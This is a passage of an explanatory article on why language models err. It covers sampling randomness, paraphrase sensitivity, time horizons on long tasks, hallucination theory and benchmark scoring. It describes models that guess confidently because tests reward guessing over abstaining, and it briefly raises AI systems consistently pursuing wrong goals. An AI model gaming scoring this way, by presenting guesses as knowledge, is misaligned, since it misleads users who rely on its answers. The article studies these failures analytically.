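where $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at $T=1$ the right digit in a calculation has a probability of 95% and a wrong digit has the other 5%. One run in twenty will contain the wrong digit, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

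Even then, two runs can differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A server handles many users' requests at once, and the number of requests can change how its chips group the additions inside the model. The resulting discrepancies are usually harmless, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny discrepancy can change which one scores higher, and the two texts diverge from there.

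The wording of a question matters more. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions in different words, with each model set to always output its most probable next token. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. People compared about 1,250 pairs of originals and paraphrases, and judged the two questions to be equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases.

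Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in an average. On one factual test, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all the wordings of each question. Yet the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, for example because a right answer had become a wrong one. In the worst case, a small model on another test, the result changed on 23% of questions. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally steadier.

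All 13 models are old (they include GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Qwen 3), so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the problem persists, since the failures it reports are concentrated on single variants within a family of related questions, though these variants differ in more than wording.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by having the model rephrase the question several times before answering. They report that this improved six of seven models, and the share of correct answers did rise. But the main change in GPT-3.5 was that it declined to answer less often. Its share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

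Finally, larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggested that this may be because a more capable model often has more ways to do a task. A small model may be able to fix a bug in only one way, while a large one could patch the function, rewrite it or change the code that calls it, and a slight difference early in the run can change which method it uses. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has shown how much of the variation comes from the choice between methods.

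### Random and systematic errors

Whether a model's errors are random or systematic determines what would fix them. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again is useless. If its wrong answers vary, several attempts together will be better than one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the proportions with a standard identity from statistics,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

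where bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence. An agent that passes a software test in two runs out of ten, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, has an average of 0.2. Its squared bias is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and its variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. These add up to its failure rate of 0.8, so its incoherence is 20%.

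The researchers were concerned with safety, because an AI system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would pose a different danger from one that made random errors, which they compare to the cause of an industrial accident. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally at least 30 times per question.

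Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting, and not only because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. When a model answered the same question many times, its longer runs had clearly more random errors than its shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Instructing a model to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most models. Without that instruction, a run may grow long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues think it likely that a larger reasoning allowance helps by giving the model room to go back and correct mistakes, but they did not test this.

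The findings on size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but at least as random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Larger models may look more erratic on hard questions partly because they no longer fail them every time. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from two passes in ten to eight becomes four times as incoherent.

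A toy experiment gives cleaner support. The researchers trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there consistently.

Averaging several answers reduces the random part of a model's error. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias did not change. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. The exam questions and programming tasks had agreed right answers, so these experiments can't measure how often a badly chosen training goal would make a model misbehave consistently.

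### Why long tasks fail

Small failure rates matter more in work with many steps. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, a 99% success rate per step gives a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of finishing 100 steps. A rate of 99.9% gives about 90%. An agent that needs to finish a 100-step task 99% of the time can fail only about one step in 10,000. The same multiplication applies to the separate claims in a long answer.

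Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a model of how agents fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work a human would do in that time. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like a radioactive sample. If $T_{50}$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

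$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The data came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its curve passes through those success rates. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

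Later analysis counted against the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the original model. With $k$ below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as the models improved, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions give very different results at high success rates:

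| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate ($k=1$) | Longest task, falling failure rate ($k=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 30 seconds |

METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work would require, are deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report them. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

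### What METR has measured

METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over an hour. After METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% figure was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon and warns against taking the number literally, because the benchmark has few tasks that long. From 12 hours, the constant-rate model would predict an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and the falling-rate version 1.8 hours, both well above METR's estimate of just over an hour. If the true 50% horizon were near the bottom of the range, however, the falling-rate version would predict about 50 minutes, so the measurement doesn't rule that version out.

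The 80% figure also depends on how METR fits its curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

Horizons have grown since then. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

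These are mostly self-contained software tasks that a program can grade, and models may succeed much less often on other tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI has published about work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. These ratios are rough because they compare extrapolations on one kind of task with measurements on another, but a factor of 30 is hard to explain as noise.

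### Where recovery comes in

An agent that introduces a bug can see a test fail and fix the bug, as programmers usually do. Ord's constant rate leaves out such recoveries and counts every mistake as fatal. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then ruins the task, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% with no repairs to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

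A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same falling failure rate even if agents never repaired a mistake. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running after several hours are disproportionately easy. Ord raised this possibility in the original paper. The falling rate therefore does not establish that agents recover in this way, and the lower value of $k$ for humans does not establish that people do it better.

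METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence of such a mixture. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came purely from a constant risk per minute, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks.

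The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, doubling the length of a task would reduce an agent's chance of success by much less than squaring it would. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore explains fairly well why long tasks are harder, but it is a poor way to calculate the success rate on any particular task.

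### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, describes progress towards dependable systems as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy claims that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works nine times in ten may therefore represent only a small part of the work needed to make a product.

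If that is right, returns fall quickly, because each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort as the last but prevents only a tenth as many failures. Ordinary software has a similar problem with rare faults, such as those Zhao describes in IBM products.

Ord's constant-rate model comes closest to a quantitative argument for the claim. At high success rates, each additional nine of reliability cuts the length of task an agent can handle by a factor of ten. Recovering that length takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, which is about two years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original data and about one year at the 3.6 months in the latest update. If the failure rate instead falls during a task, each nine cuts the task length by a factor of about 46 and takes 5.5 doublings to recover, so agents gain nines more slowly but still at equal intervals.

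Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, each could cost much more than the last, because developers' spending on training has grown quickly. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured at 50% and 80% success continues to 99.9%, where METR has no measurements.

When a model's errors are random, running it several times and taking the majority answer can make it more reliable. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 80% of independent runs. The majority answer is right 89.6% of the time with 3 runs, 99.3% with 13, and 99.94% with 23, so each additional nine of reliability takes about ten more runs. If the model gets a question wrong on most runs, adding runs makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

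On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four runs and a 97.5% chance of doing so in all four. Almost all its remaining errors are therefore ones it makes every time. Taking a majority vote across runs would remove very few of them, and removing the rest would require the model to get better at answering the questions.

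## Why does learning from text produce falsehoods along with knowledge?

The errors that a model makes on every run aren't due to chance. Some of them come from pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting text whether or not the text is true.

Suppose that 70% of the passages in a training collection that begin "If you break a mirror, you will have" go on to promise seven years of bad luck, while the other 30% say something else. A model that gives the superstition a probability of $q$ earns an average score on these passages of

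$$0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log (1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, and would do exactly the same if the 70% were right.

Learning from text works for most well-known facts. Nearly everyone who writes down the capital of France writes "Paris", and people who get it wrong give different answers, so the most likely continuation is also true. It fails when many people write the same false thing, whether as a mistake, superstition or fiction. It also fails when the form of a statement is predictable but its content isn't. A model trained on thousands of obituaries will put a date after a person's name and "was born on", even if the training text never gave that person's birthday.

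### Falsehoods copied from people

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat common human errors, which they call imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One example is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed.

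The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human figure of 94% comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. This is what one would expect if the models were copying people, since a model that has learned its training text well may repeat the superstitions in it. By contrast, when GPT-3 answered 1241 × 123 with 14812 (the right answer is 152,643), the error showed that it had learned too little from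 the text, and a larger model should do better.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could also have made larger models seem less truthful. They tested their first drafts on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437 questions, then used what they had learned to write 380 more. This would make the largest GPT-3 look less truthful even if size had no effect. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to select the questions, showed the same decline. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Imitation is therefore the more likely explanation for many of the false answers, although GPT-Neo/J is similar enough to GPT-3 to share other weaknesses with it.

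The scoring rule also favored small models, because they gave more answers that were true but useless. That can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they did not have to write anything.

### Did the trend reverse?

Research published in 2023 found that the decline on tests of this kind can turn into a rise once models are large enough. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, tried to locate the turning point using the scores of 63 base models from 16 families. The study takes the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA as its measure of truthfulness. Its measure of reasoning is HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday situation. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin calculates

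$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}},$$

which is negative when one score rises and the other falls. In Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Amin puts the change of sign at about 3.5 billion parameters. Below that size the two abilities conflict, and above it they rise together.

The 3.5 billion figure applies only to Pythia. Amin's estimates for other families range from 0.12 billion for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Phi and Qwen3 families show no conflict at any size tested.

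The evidence is weak even for Pythia. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest model in the family. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models. With a correlation so close to −1, truthfulness must have fallen in almost a straight line as HellaSwag scores rose, up to the 12-billion-parameter model, so any upturn was slight.

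The evidence for the upper range is partly circular. Amin sorts models into phases by the sign of $\gamma$, then reports that the two scores are positively correlated among models in the positive phase. Amin presents the OLMo family as independent confirmation, but the evidence consists of two models with identical TruthfulQA scores, and the formula that places them at the turning point was itself set using OLMo's scores. An extension to 34 recent models compares scores on programming and science questions and doesn't measure truthfulness.

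In several model families trained on ordinary web text, TruthfulQA scores fall as small models grow and then recover at larger sizes. Families trained on more carefully selected text don't show the initial fall. This fits the idea that models imitate their training text, because a model that better predicts text with fewer misconceptions should repeat fewer of them. But Amin acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed between the Qwen generations compared. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so some of the later models may have trained on its questions and answers.

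The larger-is-less-truthful trend was therefore real for the models of 2021, but it was not a general law. Post-training reduces common misconceptions further.

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would still make things up even if its training text contained no false statements. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors, and define the error rate, $\text{err}$, as the probability that the model generates a text from $E$.

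A model could avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reproducing documents from its training data word for word. The proof therefore has to use the fact that pretraining fits a model to the language as a whole, which rules out both of these models because they predict new text poorly.

The main step is to connect writing text with judging whether text is valid. In a simple quiz, a coin toss decides each item. Heads produces a valid text, drawn as often as it occurs in real writing, and tails produces an error picked at random from $E$. The player has to say which it is. Anyone with a language model can play by answering "valid" when the model gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong answers in this quiz is written $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

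Every wrong answer in the quiz comes with errors in the model's own writing:

- **The player accepts a false text.** The quiz shows any particular false text with probability $1/(2|E|)$. The player accepted it because the model's probability of writing it is above $1/|E|$, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the quiz shows it.
- **The player rejects a valid text.** The model then gives too little probability to something people really write. If the model puts about as much probability below the threshold in total as real text does, something else has to make up the difference. Valid texts can supply only a little, because each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

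Adding the two together gives

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the model's probability that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The bound allows a low error rate on spelling and grammar, since these follow patterns and a good model can tell correct forms from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates the same probability. The player then rejects the true date along with the 364 false ones and gets half the quiz items wrong. Doubling that half gives 1, so the model's error rate for that person must be over 99% if $\delta$ is close to zero.

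Errors can also occur because a model is badly suited to a task, not just because facts are rare. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model fixed this error, for which more data would not have been the obvious remedy.

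### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how often a base model will be asked a question it has no information about. This rate is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

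Suppose a collection contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the collection doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so it also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the collection never mentions. This way of estimating the unseen goes back to Alan Turing. A model trained on the collection can only guess those birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which gives an error rate of about 19.9%.

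The model may have memorised the 20 million birthdays that appear once. They matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing.

The formal result includes some allowances. With $N$ training examples, a singleton rate of $\text{sr}$, and $|E|$ now standing for the number of wrong answers to each question, at least 99% of the time

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

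With 100 million statements, 364 wrong dates per person and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. With one million statements it is 7.7%, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large collections. The same theorem shows that some model with $\delta = 0$ has an error rate close to the lowest the singleton rate allows, so the true minimum can't be much higher than the bound.

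More data helps models learn common facts far more than rare ones. In a random collection of 10 million documents, a fact mentioned in one document per million has a 0.005% chance of being absent, while a fact mentioned in one per billion has a 99% chance. With ten times as many documents, the common fact is practically certain to appear, but the rare one still has a 90% chance of being absent. A larger collection also brings in new people who are mentioned only once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) contrasts dates that appear only in a single obituary with the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong.

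They also describe an error that the singleton rate does not explain. Models became notorious for inventing references, yet few references should be singletons, because people usually mention a published article in several places, such as the author's web page and other articles' reference lists. The researchers suggest that the models were poor at storing titles, which a database does better. If so, it is less surprising that Queen and Zou found invented references had nearly disappeared, since better models could store titles better without anyone having to supply missing facts.

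### What the argument assumes

The bound depends above all on calibration, meaning a small $\delta$. Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence expressed in its answers.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose that 70% of real text lies above the threshold but the model puts only 60% of its probability there. Raising all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. If the model is flexible enough, training keeps making such improvements until none is left. A small $\delta$ is also a weak condition, because $\delta$ compares totals at only one threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it.

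A model can escape the bound if it isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text, so its $\delta$ is large and it would predict text badly. The theorem therefore applies to base models, but not necessarily to products that have been post-trained. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

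Other assumptions make the bound conservative. Real training text contains errors, which should raise the error rate, and there are usually several ways to state a fact. The singleton result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Users who ask only about celebrities will see fewer errors than the theorem predicts, while users who ask about obscure people, such as genealogists, will see more.

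The definition of an error has also changed. Kalai and Vempala first published the singleton result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines truth only by what the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia doesn't say. The 2025 version directly separates valid statements from errors and adds questions and "I don't know" answers, which brings it closer to what people mean by hallucination.

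The argument explains well why a base model makes up obscure facts and why better text can't completely prevent this, but not why chatbots still do so after post-training. The same researchers attribute that largely to tests that reward guessing.

### Do long answers get worse as they go on?

Long answers often begin with familiar facts and move on to obscure ones, so we should expect from the singleton argument that errors become more common towards the end. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) proposes another cause, that one false claim makes the next more likely, and reports that this problem grows with model size.

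Chakrabarti tested 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long factual answers with their reasoning mode off. The prompts asked for biographies of 64 people, answers on 401 general topics (the LongFact++ benchmark), and descriptions of 48 things that users had asked real chatbots about. A Claude model split each answer into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported, usually after a web search. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve showing how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start to the end of an answer.

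Qwen3's results on the general topics show both the pattern and the difficulty of interpreting it. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
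| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model makes far fewer errors at the start of its answers, but they multiply by about two and a half by the end, while the smallest model's errors hardly increase. Even so, the largest model is much more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the beginning. Accuracy declines most steeply in percentage points at 4 billion parameters. The smallest model loses 24% of its starting accuracy and the largest loses 19%, so by that measure the larger model declines more slowly.

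The headline finding, that decay grows up to 39-fold with model size, has the same weakness. The figure is a 229.6% rise in the 32-billion-parameter model's error rate on biographies divided by a 5.8% rise in the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model was already wrong in 90% of its opening claims, so its error rate could not have risen by more than about 11%.

Log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of supported to unsupported claims) avoid most of this problem because they have no floor or ceiling. On that scale, Qwen3's decline on general topics is 0.40 for the smallest model, 1.00 at 4 billion parameters, 0.81 at 14 billion and 1.14 at 32 billion. The very smallest models seem to decline less, but there is no clear trend from 4 billion parameters upwards. Nearly all the models became less accurate as their answers went on, but this evidence falls well short of showing that reliability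 gets worse with size.

The models tested were more likely to make an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. Among answers that contained both, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed a supported claim with an unsupported one 29% of the time, and followed an unsupported claim with another 50% of the time. The gap was smaller for the smallest model, at 74% and 80%. This pattern doesn't prove that the first error caused the second. A model may know a musician's albums but nothing about the musician's childhood, and will then make several mistakes in a row when it gets to the childhood.

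Chakrabarti tested whether one false claim causes others by using a larger model to adjust the smaller model's choice of words after a false claim. The adjustment made the smaller model less likely to pick words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result shows that later errors can be prevented. However, the larger model's probabilities also reflect its knowledge of the facts, so the improvement may come partly from that knowledge and not only from stopping one error from leading to another.

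No human checked a sample of the Claude model's labels. An unsupported claim may be true even though the search found no evidence for it, and this is more likely with the obscure details that tend to come late in an answer. The models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and the study leaves out the reasoning modes that current systems rely on.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

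Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to show that no language model can ever be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof starts from these premises:

- A language model is a computable function, meaning a program that takes any finite string of text and always finishes with an output.
- For every input there is exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function $f$.
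- A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, there is at least one input on which its output differs from $f$.
- The models in question can be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible inputs. This holds for present-day models, because all of them finish their computations within known time limits.

The proof then constructs a ground truth that contradicts every model on the list. It makes the correct answer to the first question different from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question different from the second model's, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

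| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | yes |

Each model is wrong on at least the question where its answer is in bold. This method is called diagonalisation, and Georg Cantor used it to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If the answers can be any text, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, and then every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The result applies to any computable model, because the list can consist of just that model.

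The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about real models doesn't follow from it. The proof constructs a ground truth from the models' answers so as to contradict them. This shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong in the real one. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world. That is fair for some hard computational problems, but nobody has any reason to think that the facts of medicine or history are arranged to contradict a list of programs.

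A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model gets every question after the twentieth wrong, users will see an error about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show this in general in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove a slightly stronger version of the impossibility result, and also that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as anyone likes. Their theorem assumes nothing about patterns in the truth, so it could require far more data than exists. It still shows that a shortage of data, or a poor method of learning from it, is a better explanation for practical failures than the limits of computation.

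The proof's most important premise is that every input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is something else. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a program that always gave that reply would never hallucinate, and the proof would fail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short article on the work of Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

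The proof doesn't support some of the practical lessons that writers have drawn from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and that outside aids such as document search are therefore indispensable. Search may well be useful, but a model combined with a search program and a fixed collection of documents is itself a computable function. If the theorem shows that the model must hallucinate, it shows the same for the combination.

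Abstention makes a model less useful. A program that always answers "I don't know" is useless, and one that answers only from a fixed list is hardly better than a reference book. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A developer can therefore avoid falsehoods by accepting a model that leaves some questions unanswered, including some it would have answered correctly. The number of unanswered questions depends on how well the model can distinguish what it has learned from guesses.

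## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

How often a model makes false statements depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues separated the two by comparing two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no instructions about guessing, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore knew slightly more, and its accuracy was lower in the first test because it had declined to guess.

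### The arithmetic of guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for much of the hallucination that remains after post-training. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better on average when the search fails.

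Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 60 correctly but would have to guess at random on the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 false statements.

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If an error costs $L$ points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

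To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty, which gives $L = t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. In the exam above, the guesser's score falls to $70 - 3 \times 30 = -20$ and the honest model still has 60. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

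Exam boards have long used penalties for wrong answers, for example in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. Without a stated penalty, the right level of caution is unclear, because it depends on how the answer will be used. An invented expansion of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry.

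### What the leading benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge tests), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, saying "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

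Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards are not a representative sample. One of the leaderboards belongs to a project with hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers publish results on many of the ten, so their scoring matters more than you would expect from only ten benchmarks.

Some evaluations have since begun to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Anthropic has begun to report a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which an agent loses all credit for a material hallucination, even if its work meets every other requirement. That discourages making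 things up, but an agent that hands in nothing presumably gets no credit either.

### How AA-Omniscience measures hallucination

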